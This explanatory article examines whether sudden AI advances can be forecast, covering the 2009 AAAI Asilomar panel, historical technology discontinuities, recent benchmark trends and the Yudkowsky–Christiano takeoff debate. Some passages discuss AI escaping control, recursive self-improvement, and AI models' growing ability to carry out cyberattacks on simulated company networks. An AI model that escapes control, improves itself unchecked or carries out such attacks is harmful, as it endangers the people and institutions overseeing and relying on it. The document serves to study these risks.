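# Can sudden advances in AI be foreseen, and how could an expert panel judge which would be disruptive and when?

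## What was the first panel asked to foresee, and what makes an advance sudden, unexpected or disruptive?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with systems that perceive, learn, reason and decide. The capabilities of these systems, meaning the tasks they can perform, have grown unevenly since the 1950s, with long periods of disappointment and some startling successes. Forecasting AI means estimating which capabilities will come next, and when. These forecasts matter to people who write laws, run hospitals or defend computer networks, because most of the preparations they could make take years.

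In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Grosz and Stone (2018), two of its twenty-five members, write in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that Horvitz meant it largely as a reflection within the field. He also had an outside audience in mind. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said AAAI would have to make some statement sooner or later because people in technology circles were talking so loudly about the rise of intelligent machines.

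### The charge and the three groups

In its written charge, which it still publishes, AAAI asked the panel to do much more than reassure the public. The panel was to consider the "nature and timing of potential AI successes", including systems that match or surpass human abilities, and work out how these successes might lead to disruptive changes in society. It was also to make predictions and suggest what people could usefully do in advance.

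The panel worked in three focus groups. David McAllester, a computer scientist in Chicago, led the group on pace, concerns and control, which dealt with the fear that machines would escape their makers' control. David Waltz of Columbia University led the group on ethics and law. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California led "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". That title covers two tasks, identifying which advances could be disruptive and estimating when they would come, and a panel can do the first without attempting the second.

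In January 2009, according to the National Academies' *Meetings and Speakers*, Horvitz gave a talk called "Prediction, Expectation, … and Surprise" to a committee on forecasting disruptive technologies at the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. About six weeks later, on 21 and 22 February, the panel met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, after months of email and telephone calls.

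The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to decide what to do about recombinant DNA, the new technique of splicing genetic material from one organism into another. But in their summary of the panel's work, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) warned against taking the comparison too far. The biologists had faced rapid discoveries and had already halted some of their experiments. AI, they wrote, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

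### What became of the question about timing

Several panel members briefed colleagues at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in July 2009. IJCAI's announcement, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, still listed "the nature and timing of disruptive advances" as the subject of one of the three groups. The chairs' interim report, published a month later, uses the heading "Subgroup on Shorter-Term Challenges" for what is almost certainly the same group. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist and panel member, combined the two descriptions in her 2015 slide deck *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, which calls Tambe's group "Potential Disruptive Advances Over the Short-term". The word "disruptive" occurs only once in the interim report, in a passage about what the general public expects of AI.

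Under the new heading, Horvitz and Selman described areas that deserved more research, including the use of AI to protect people's privacy and collaboration between people and machines. The latter included smooth handovers of control and systems that can explain their reasoning and uncertainty. In the most forward-looking passage, on crime, they wrote that future viruses and worms might draw on richer learning and reasoning, study individuals or organisations over long periods, and then take costly actions in secret. They knew of no such attack, but thought it wise to start work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection before any evidence of one appeared.

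Panel members described the same worry more specifically to the New York Times. They asked what a criminal could do with a speech synthesiser that passes for a human being, and what would happen if someone used AI to mine personal information from smartphones. These have held up well as forecasts of the kinds of misuse to expect, and fraud with imitated voices is now a familiar crime. But neither the newspaper's account nor the interim report gives a date or probability for any of it, so a bank or police force reading them in 2009 could not have told whether to prepare for 2012 or for 2040.

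The chairs were firmer about the largest possible disruption, though hardly more exact. They reported "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. McAllester's group suggested outreach to explain the "low likelihood" of radical outcomes, but the chairs did not write how low it was or over what period. Some panelists reasonably asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion", which any estimate of its probability would require, and for research into its possible varieties.

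The summary also obscured a wide disagreement among the panelists. Campbell (2009), in *Smart machines*, covered the panel's conclusions for the magazine New Scientist. A blog's short digest of that article, *artificial intelligence update 28* (2009), reports that the panelists' guesses for human-level AI ranged from 20 years to 1,000. McAllester was near the early end. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*, describes a conversation that summer in which McAllester would not commit to a date, but thought computers could outthink humans within the next couple of decades and certainly would eventually. The interim report did not show that the man in charge of the group that wanted to tell the public about low likelihoods took the prospect quite seriously.

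McAllester also came closer than the published findings to a usable forecast, because he put two milestones in order and gave an observable sign of the first. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and would notice this when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. Later, a computer would be able to improve itself repeatedly, which he called the AI chain reaction. Anyone who has used a chatbot in 2026 would probably count the first milestone as passed, but his prediction is hard to score because he gave no year or probability for it.

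A fuller report might have supplied what was missing, and The New York Times expected one before the end of 2009. In August of that year, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the final report had "not yet been issued". That sentence is unchanged in a reprint, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), in a book of essays on the singularity. In 2018, Grosz and Stone sent readers who wanted the findings to AAAI's web page. In June 2026, that page had the chairs' report and the slides from the July briefing, but nothing later. A final report very probably never came out, and Tambe's group never published an answer to the second half of its title.

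### How the organisers looked back

About five years after Asilomar, Selman gave a talk on how opinion had changed. He recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel generally felt developments in AI called for careful study but not urgent action. Warnings came from outside the field, and members found them alarmist. By the time of his talk, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

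Selman's main reason was progress in machine perception. For more than fifty years, researchers had written programs for planning, search and reasoning, assuming that something else would give the machine a description of its surroundings. He cited Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, which he said drove around "blind". Now systems were starting to see and hear, and researchers could connect decades of older techniques to real input. He gave much of the credit to deep learning, the training of neural networks (programs built from many simple connected units) with many layers between input and output. He added in an aside that this advance "was not anticipated/predicted", and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks before it came.

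Grosz's 2015 slides listed, among the panel's findings, technical surprises that might cause a jump in capabilities, with "deep learning" as the example. If the panel discussed that example in 2009, some members foresaw that deep learning might bring such a surprise. But the interim report does not mention it, and Selman, who co-wrote the report, remembered no such foresight. More likely, the panel discussed surprises in general and Grosz added the example afterwards, when everyone knew of deep learning.

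Itamar Arel, who was not on the panel, came closer than it did. In a reply included in the 2012 reprint, he read the panel's conclusions as a reflection of the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought a breakthrough might well come in the "not so distant future", and named deep machine learning as an example of the brain-inspired work he found promising. This was a good forecast, but its timing was vague, as forecasts' timing usually is, since "not so distant" can cover almost any outcome.

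Horvitz drew a practical conclusion from the panel. He designed a much longer successor, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University, whose panels report at intervals of about five years. In his founding memo, Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, put "technical trends and surprises" first among the topics and set three questions under it:

- What can we expect of the technology's growing competence, in the near term and further off?
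- "What might surprise us on the technical front?"
- How well have people predicted advances in AI in the past?

The last of these is the most useful addition. The interim report doesn't review old forecasts, although it notes that computing had already produced efficiencies people could not have imagined two decades earlier. A group that believes this has reason to ask about the limits of its own imagination. The question about surprise is the awkward one, because an advance that a panel can confidently name and date would no longer surprise it much.

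### Four properties of an advance

Much of the confusion in these discussions comes from the word "sudden". People use it for advances that are fast, that break a trend, that nobody expected, or that disrupt many people's lives. An advance can have any one of these properties without the others.

An advance is rapid if capability rises a great deal in a short time. To see whether it has, researchers need a measure, and the usual one is a benchmark: a fixed set of tasks on which they score one AI system after another. An advance is discontinuous if the new score lies far above what the earlier trend predicted. Forecasters can state the size of that step in years of earlier progress. Suppose the best score on a benchmark has climbed by 4 points a year and stood at 56 last year, so that the trend points to 60 now. A new system scores 84. The step above the trend is 24 points, and at the old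 rate of 4 points a year those points would have taken six years:

(84 − 60) ÷ 4 = 6 years.

If a quantity grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation works on a logarithmic scale, where that growth becomes a straight line.

In that example the score rose by 28 points in one year. If scores on another benchmark had been rising by 28 points every year, its latest gain would be just as rapid, but its discontinuity would be zero because extending the past trend would have predicted it.

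An advance is unexpected if informed forecasters had given it a low probability of arriving by the date it came. Whether an advance is unexpected therefore depends on people's forecasts as well as on the technology. According to Selman, the core ideas of deep learning dated from the mid-1980s, but it had needed several orders of magnitude more data and training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Most researchers did not expect the advance, although everyone in the field could see that computing power had been growing for decades. Selman's slides cannot show whether the capability itself departed from its earlier trend, since he presented no series of scores.

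Whether an advance is unexpected also depends on whose expectations are considered. Arel saw promise in deep learning when many specialists had turned elsewhere. At a workshop on technological surprise, the National Academies found that surprise often arises because producers and users of scientific and technical intelligence have no shared understanding of a new technology. An advance can therefore surprise government officials even if researchers already know about it. A panel that calls an advance unexpected should say who did not expect it and, ideally, have their earlier estimates in writing.

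A disruptive advance forces large, quick changes on institutions, markets or security. Better capability does not guarantee such changes. Horvitz complained in 2014 that machine learning could already cut costs and save lives in healthcare but was not widely used, and Grosz gave the prediction of hospital infections as an example. An advance can also be disruptive without being sudden or unexpected. The panel's members in 2009 expected criminal uses that could develop from gradual improvements in speech synthesis and data mining, and these could still do serious damage once the tools became cheap enough for ordinary criminals.

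A panel needs different evidence to judge whether an advance is sudden, unexpected or disruptive. It can find a discontinuity in a long series of scores, but it cannot use those scores to predict whether hospitals will buy the product. To establish that an advance was unexpected, it needs a record of what people believed beforehand. Memory is a poor substitute, as the doubt about Grosz's slide illustrates.

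### What it takes to have foreseen something

The 2009 panel foresaw a good deal by a loose standard, including voice impersonation. Under a stricter and more useful standard, a person or panel should count as having foreseen an advance only if they stated the probability that a clearly described event would happen within a range of dates, and did so early enough for someone to act.

A panel has to describe an advance before estimating when it will arrive. Estimates for human-level AI ranged from 20 to 1,000 years, and some of that gap may have come from panelists picturing different machines. As an invented example, Tambe's group could have written that it saw a 40 per cent chance that by the end of 2016 a court would convict someone of fraud committed with a synthetic copy of a real person's voice, and an 85 per cent chance by the end of 2026. Readers could have disagreed with those figures,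 planned around them and checked them later.

If a forecaster gives an event a 40 per cent chance and it happens, we still learn little about how good the forecaster is. A collection of forecasts can be graded on calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Out of a hundred events that a well-calibrated panel puts at 40 per cent, about forty should happen. Nobody can check the calibration of a panel that forecasts only once or only about the far future, so it also needs to make a good number of smaller forecasts that fall due within a few years.

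Inexpensive precautions can be justified without knowing the date or odds of a danger. Horvitz and Selman were right to recommend research on AI-assisted crime before any case had come to light, and they needed no probability to do so. Research grants and vigilance cost little and do no harm if the danger is slow to arrive. Dates and odds matter much more for a ban, an expensive overhaul of security or the retraining of a whole trade, where acting ten years early may be nearly as wasteful as acting late.

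The lead time needed, meaning the interval between a usable warning and the event, depends on the remedy. The biologists of 1975 could stop particular experiments and contain others behind physical barriers, and their meeting led to guidelines under which the research continued. Selman doubted that AI offered such a convenient remedy. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that it would be much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomy that driverless cars require. A few months' warning may be enough to halt an experiment, but rules for a technology already built into cars and trading systems take far longer to agree. A panel therefore has to specify the remedy before it can judge whether its forecast came in time.

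## How often has technology jumped, and has AI?

A panel deciding whether to expect sudden advances in AI can begin with how often other technologies have advanced suddenly. The fullest count is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) explains why the group began counting. People who estimate when advanced AI will arrive from its rate of progress and how far it has to go are assuming that progress is gradual. If progress comes in leaps, those measurements are much less useful.

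By 2020 the group had studied 37 trends (its project page counts 38), from building heights to book prices. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported that ten events each put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a ceramic superconductor.

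### Turning a step into years

The researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered bounties. For each candidate, they looked for a measure with a usable historical record, then calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each point was. In AI Impacts' example, a technology that had been gaining 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 units in five years, which puts it 95 years ahead.

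The group ignored steps of less than ten years and called those of a hundred or more "large". It then added a judgement by eye, because a new point on a short or noisy record can fall a century away from the best-fitting line without being strong evidence of a jump. Grace called a discontinuity "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation. Of 39 large discontinuities, 14 were robust. They came from just ten events, since one event can cause discontinuities in several measures. Flashes of light from argon gas in 1943 were about a thousand years ahead of the trend in brightness but did not qualify as robust.

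Grace acknowledges that much of the data is shaky, but she expected more careful work to change no more than about three of the ten entries on the list.

### Bombs, superconductors and aircraft

Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. In her 2015 article, Grace counted fewer than two doublings in the previous 1,100 years, then more than eleven at once, a jump equal to about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The group later estimated about 7,000 years. On a linear scale, the same figures would give about three million years.

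Physicists discovered nuclear fission only a few years before the Manhattan Project, and by the time anyone understood that a bomb was possible, building one was already worth an enormous effort. The project cost around $23 billion in 2018 money. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so engineers could not work up to the bomb through a series of slightly weaker ones.

Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The first, mercury, was found in 1911 to work below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and the record temperature then rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year for decades. Physicists thought the leading theory, from 1957, ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 a ceramic reached roughly that limit. Ceramic was an odd material for a superconductor, but the new record was only 26 years ahead of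 the trend. The next year a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend, and from then on the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Anyone who took the first ceramic seriously had about a year's warning of the larger jump.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, and on one of AI Impacts' measures it came 351 years early. Aircraft had been improving steadily since 1903. The Wright brothers' first machine could match the speed of an ocean liner, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached some 1,600 miles, so sixteen years of improvement showed up in the record all at once. Long-range missiles repeated the pattern in 1957. Grace points out that someone who tracked rocket speeds rather than Atlantic crossing speeds could plausibly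 have forecast that jump.

In each of these cases, a new kind of technology displaced an old one on the measure. Fission replaced chemical explosives, ceramics replaced metals, and aircraft replaced ships. Most of the jumps also involved a threshold, but they differ greatly in how far ahead they could have been foreseen. The flight could have been expected even though it was a huge discontinuity, whereas nobody could have predicted the bomb from a chart of chemical explosives. A panel therefore does better to look at what is improving just outside its chosen measure than to study the measure's own curve more closely.

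### What the count implies for AI

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one large robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It therefore should not be read as a one-in-three chance that AI will jump.

That frequency is also per trend, and many of the trends run for centuries. Averaged across trends, the yearly rate was about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a single measure has about a 1 per cent chance of a century-sized step in the next ten years, and a panel watching a hundred unrelated measures should expect about one such step a decade. Pooling all the years of all the trends instead lowers the yearly rate to around 0.02 per cent, largely because of ancient records spanning thousands of years.

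Whether a technology appears to have jumped can depend on the measure and the trend chosen. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace puts it some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve that also fits the earlier record. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* measures length instead. The ship was not quite twice as long as its predecessors, and nobody built a longer one for 41 years. Sempere also found that the choice of trend mattered for the time needed to circle the Earth. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of a linear trend and 27.5 years ahead of a logarithmic one.

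Discontinuities were most common in measures of a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 measures of that kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the rest. One likely reason is that designers can push a single feature very far by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun fired a shell about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried little explosive. Nuclear weapons made explosions more powerful but did not clearly make them cheaper. Many AI benchmarks are closer to measures of a single feature than to measures of overall usefulness, so a panel should be less surprised by a jump on an individual benchmark than by a jump in a broad index.

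### A test of whether anyone can predict the steps

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026), an October 2026 preprint, examines predictability with far more data, though from electronics rather than AI. It uses about 1.74 million records from the catalogues of two component distributors. "Punctuated equilibrium" is a term from biology for long periods of little change broken by short bursts. To look for this pattern in components, the researchers tracked the best 1 per cent of products on each capability, such as memory speed, and counted an advance when that level rose by at least about 26 per cent between observations.

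In 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of 63 bursts of advance lasted a single observed year. Where the next two years could also be tracked, the first step accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the three-year gain. Some of this concentration comes from the method, because the leading level is defined so that it can never fall, and gaps in the catalogues can make several years' progress appear as one observation. The pattern has not yet been compared with what smooth progress would produce under the same rules.

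Their forecasting test is more useful to a panel. For 204 capabilities, they tried to predict which years would bring an advance, training the statistical model only on earlier years. One version used four facts about each capability's history. Another added twenty indicators of its market, including competition between manufacturers and the spread of products on sale. Adding the indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the fuller model gave probabilities between 20 and 30 per cent, advances followed only about 11 per cent of the time.

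Even the simpler model predicted poorly. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the advance came, 0 if not), was 0.0980, where lower is better. Advances came in 262 of the 2,393 cases, or 11 per cent. A forecaster who had known that rate in advance and given it as the probability every time would have scored 0.0975. In these data, knowing how often advances occur was about as useful as trying to predict when they would come. AI advances may be easier to predict, because developers plan large training runs in advance, but a panel should at least compare its dated forecasts with a constant rate.

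### Four famous AI advances

AI Impacts' study covered two AI trends and found no sudden jump in either equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a 2008 result only four years ahead of trend stands out on the chart.

The other trend was image recognition. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, an annual image-labelling contest. Every other entrant in the contest's first three years mislabelled at least 25 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best error rate in 2010 as 28.2 per cent, so errors had fallen by at most 3.2 points by 2011. Even at that rate, the best error rate in 2012 would have been about 22 per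 cent, which puts AlexNet at least a year and a half ahead of the trend. Two years of data cannot support a much stronger conclusion. This was the deep-learning advance that Selman said the field had not anticipated, and it shows that an advance can surprise most specialists while departing only modestly from the measured trend.

Whether AI jumped at Go is still an open question. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AI Impacts listed Go as a particularly important case to test, using Elo ratings (a measure of playing strength based on game results) adjusted for hardware. The adjustment matters because AlphaGo used far more computing power than earlier programs. Grace's 2020 results include no measurement for Go.

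DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins with unprecedented accuracy in late 2020, came after AI Impacts had finished its count of jumps. The field's main contest takes place only every two years, so the record has few data points. The 2020 result looks many years ahead of the trend from the slow rounds before 2018, but much less far ahead of a trend that starts in 2018, when the first AlphaFold had already sped up progress.

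Better data exist for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were never scored on the same benchmarks. It sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

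OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The better of the two, o1-mini, scored 136.6, about 4 points above the trend for ordinary models. That trend was rising by 6 points a year, so o1-mini was about eight months ahead of it, but still within the range that should contain 90 per cent of new leading models by Epoch's method. Three months later the full o1 model scored 142.7, more than 8 points above the old trend. This put it well over a year ahead of trend and clearly outside the range.

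The rate also changed, with the best ECI score rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. The superconductors had followed a similar pattern, with a modest step, then a larger one, then a faster trend. Grace found sharp changes of rate in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a step is a reason to revise the forecast rather than expect a return to the old trend.

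### One model on two measures

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with its 150 points. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, almost thirteen months later, and it scored 167. At 14 or 15 points a year, the trend from GPT-5 gives 165 or 166 for that date. With the slower rate the calculation is

(167 − 165) ÷ 14 = 0.14 years,

or about seven weeks. The faster rate gives about three weeks. Epoch AI's own fitted trend, made before Astra appeared, puts the expected score at 165.3, with a 90 per cent range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra was a rapid advance over GPT-5, and almost exactly on schedule.

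The same model's score on ARC-AGI-3 looks like a dramatic jump. This benchmark is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the system has to work out for itself, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent. In September the foundation reported 62.7 per cent for Astra on its standard set-up. The foundation's July result for Claude Opus 5 falls between the two, and comparing all three results with the models' ECI scores helps explain the disagreement.

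| Model | Release (2026) | ECI | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 167 | 62.7% |

Much of the difference comes from how a single benchmark turns capability into a score. If its tasks are roughly equal in difficulty, models below that level fail nearly all of them, and a moderate improvement then lets them solve a large share. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra ECI point doubles the odds of solving a puzzle. A model that starts at 0.5 per cent and gains 4 points three times over would go to 7, then 56, then 95 per cent. At the current pace, each 4-point gain takes about three and a half months. Someone who saw only the puzzle scores would report a breakthrough, even though capability had risen steadily.

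The index also makes a change on any one test less visible by combining it with results from others. Astra's gains on other tests were more ordinary. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7 per cent for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. On a different composite index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra the same score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

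Expressing the ARC-AGI-3 jump as years of earlier progress is close to meaningless, because there are no scores from before March 2026. A straight line through the March and July scores would have reached about 40 per cent by early September, which puts Astra three or four months ahead of the trend, but that trend rests on only two points. On the day of Astra's release, the foundation also tested it with OpenAI-designed software for managing its working memory, and it scored 99.9 per cent. Comparing that score with the 0.50 per cent from March mixes the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the software around it.

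The ECI is the better guide to the overall pace of AI. A panel that needs to know whether AI can now do a particular job should look at a test of that job, and should expect the scores to change abruptly. The historical count of century-sized steps helps with neither, because a century of progress at 14 points a year would be 1,400 points on the ECI, and the whole rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra is about 41. AI is moving so fast that a jump equal to six months of progress can matter a great deal.

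### Was Claude Mythos Preview a step?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. In its system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Anthropic also calculated its own version of the ECI for the card, using additional internal tests, so the scores do not match the public ones.

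Progress on that internal index sped up sharply, but the size of the increase depends on where one places the bend in the trend line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, sets out Anthropic's two estimates. With the bend at Opus 4.5, the yearly gain rises from 15.5 points to 28.8. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but that steeper slope covers only two months and is in effect a line between two models. It is more informative to measure the step itself, and Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months early. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced and was back on the old trend. The blog's author thinks Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

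The public ECI cannot show whether Mythos Preview was a jump, because Epoch AI's September 2026 table has no score for it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5 against a trend value of 162.0. If Mythos Preview had been equally capable in April, it would have been 3 points above the trend, which is about eleven weeks early and still within the 90 per cent range. A jump equal to five months of progress on the public index is possible, but nobody has shown one.

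The case for a jump is stronger in computer security. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build working attacks from known weaknesses, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend. Some of the more dramatic results are weaker evidence than they seem. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in the best of its ten attempts.

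The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, questions whether progress should be measured against time. He sees no break in the trend after accounting for the model's greater size and the months that had passed, although he counts the renewed ability to build larger models as a break itself. Someone who plots capability against size could therefore call Mythos Preview ordinary, but the people defending computer networks have to plan by date, and they lost about seven months of preparation.

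## Why might AI capability jump, and why might it rise steadily?

Past jumps in other technologies cannot settle what AI will do next, so most arguments about its future pace start from how people build and pay for AI systems. Much of this argument grew out of a long dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated online in 2008 whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought it could. His 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* restated the problem as one about returns on investment, meaning how much more capable a system becomes when it uses its capability to improve itself.

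Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered the case for jumps in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" usually means AI's shift from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming amount. In September 2021 Yudkowsky replied to the essay section by section, and the two then debated it in a text chat.

Both men expected AI to become extremely powerful, but they disagreed about the years just before that. Christiano thought weaker systems would already have transformed the world. Yudkowsky thought life might look fairly normal until very shortly before human extinction. His fear of extinction is separate from his view of how capability grows, but it explains why he cares so little about economic measures of progress.

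### Four arguments for a jump

Yudkowsky's central argument is that general competence rests on a core of ideas, and that a system without the whole core can do well only in limited areas, however much its builders refine it. If so, whoever completes the core will see capability rise across many tasks at once. He points to AlphaGo, which added only a little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in computer Go performance.

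Christiano doubts that technology often works this way. The first version of a new idea is usually almost useless, and people improve it for years before it matters much. He thought the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helped significantly but was not a huge jump compared with simply making models larger. Reasoning models are a more recent and better-documented case. They came from an important insight, but even o1's step above the old ECI trend was far smaller than the leap Yudkowsky has in mind.

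A jump could also come from unused resources. Computing power and data pile up for many reasons, and existing methods may use them poorly. The inventors of a better method could use these resources without waiting for new factories. Yudkowsky imagines a team that gets a general system working and then makes it 100 times larger by using 100 times as many graphics chips, the processors on which most AI runs.

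Christiano thinks AlphaGo looked sudden because a large laboratory had entered a game that individual programmers and small groups had worked on until then. Even so, he put the jump at only a few years of progress. Once companies are spending all they can, none can pull ahead simply by spending more. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. Actual growth has been slower. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a planned rise of 77 per cent in the four companies' capital spending, which includes buildings and equipment of every kind.

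This reply works well against a sudden rise in spending, but less well against one in efficiency. If someone found a method that needed a hundredth of the computing power, the chips bought for the old method would suddenly become a surplus. The industry has far more chips in service than it had in 2016, so the new method could be run on a much larger scale.

The argument from the last component is that AI capability could jump because many useful things need all their parts to work. An inventor with nineteen of twenty critical ideas may have nothing that works, so the twentieth appears to produce the whole result. Yudkowsky asks where to find the company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

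An AI system's usefulness can rise steeply as it becomes more reliable, but it doesn't jump unless reliability jumps too. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A system that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time finishes the job about 1 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it finishes 12 per cent of jobs, at 95 per cent it finishes 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it finishes 82 per cent. Christiano accepts that a single fix often rescues an individual AI project, but he does not expect this at the leading edge, where teams have already found the easy fixes. People can also do the parts of a job that machines can't yet do, so he expects them to be adding only a little by the time they are no longer involved.

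Yudkowsky relies most on human evolution. He roughly estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech", yet only humans build nuclear power stations. Natural selection works by adding a small number of genes, so a fairly small change to a chimp-like brain must have made a vast range of abilities possible. He concludes that such changes exist among possible mind designs, and that AI developers could come across one.

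Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a jump, but still a weak one. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, and a trait that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve gradually. Yudkowsky replies that developers' aims do not change which designs are possible.

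*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides this disagreement into two questions. The first is whether a few simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If not, the human leap reflects a real threshold, and larger AI systems may cross a similar one. If so, evolution merely happened not to produce those changes, and the second question is whether AI developers will find all such changes early. Nobody knows the answer to either question. The human case proves that a broad leap is possible, but one example that took millions of years is weak evidence of how likely a leap is in any given decade.

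In *New report*, his 2013 announcement of the technical report, Yudkowsky also drew a narrower lesson from evolution. Brains grew larger in human ancestors even though large brains need a lot of energy, so the benefit of extra brain tissue must have been rising, presumably because the wiring had improved. For AI, this would mean better designs make additional computing power more valuable, which could produce acceleration without a sudden step.

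### Three arguments for a steady rise

Christiano's main argument is that a worse version usually comes first. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly less intelligent one that has almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky agrees that the less intelligent AI will come first, but not that its effect will be almost as large. As an analogy, he says there was certainly a pile that almost sustained a chain reaction one hour before the first nuclear reactor did so in Chicago.

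He is right about the physics. If each fission sets off 0.999 others on average, the reaction dies away, but at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations. A tiny change in the pile therefore makes an enormous difference to its output. AI that speeds up AI research might have a threshold like this, but most AI products have no obvious equivalent. For example, translation software that makes slightly more mistakes is still worth nearly as much. Christiano adds that if one system could take off in a day, a system from years earlier could have taken off in a month, and would have done so first.

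Competition among many well-funded teams is another reason to expect steady progress. If an improvement would be very profitable, several companies will look for it, and one will probably release an early version before anyone can perfect it. Yudkowsky replies that investors tend to fund what others are funding, while breakthroughs often happen elsewhere. The Wright brothers built their aircraft with a tiny fraction of the world's spending on transport, and only one team of about fifteen people, using a large company's chips, was trying to build something like AlphaGo.

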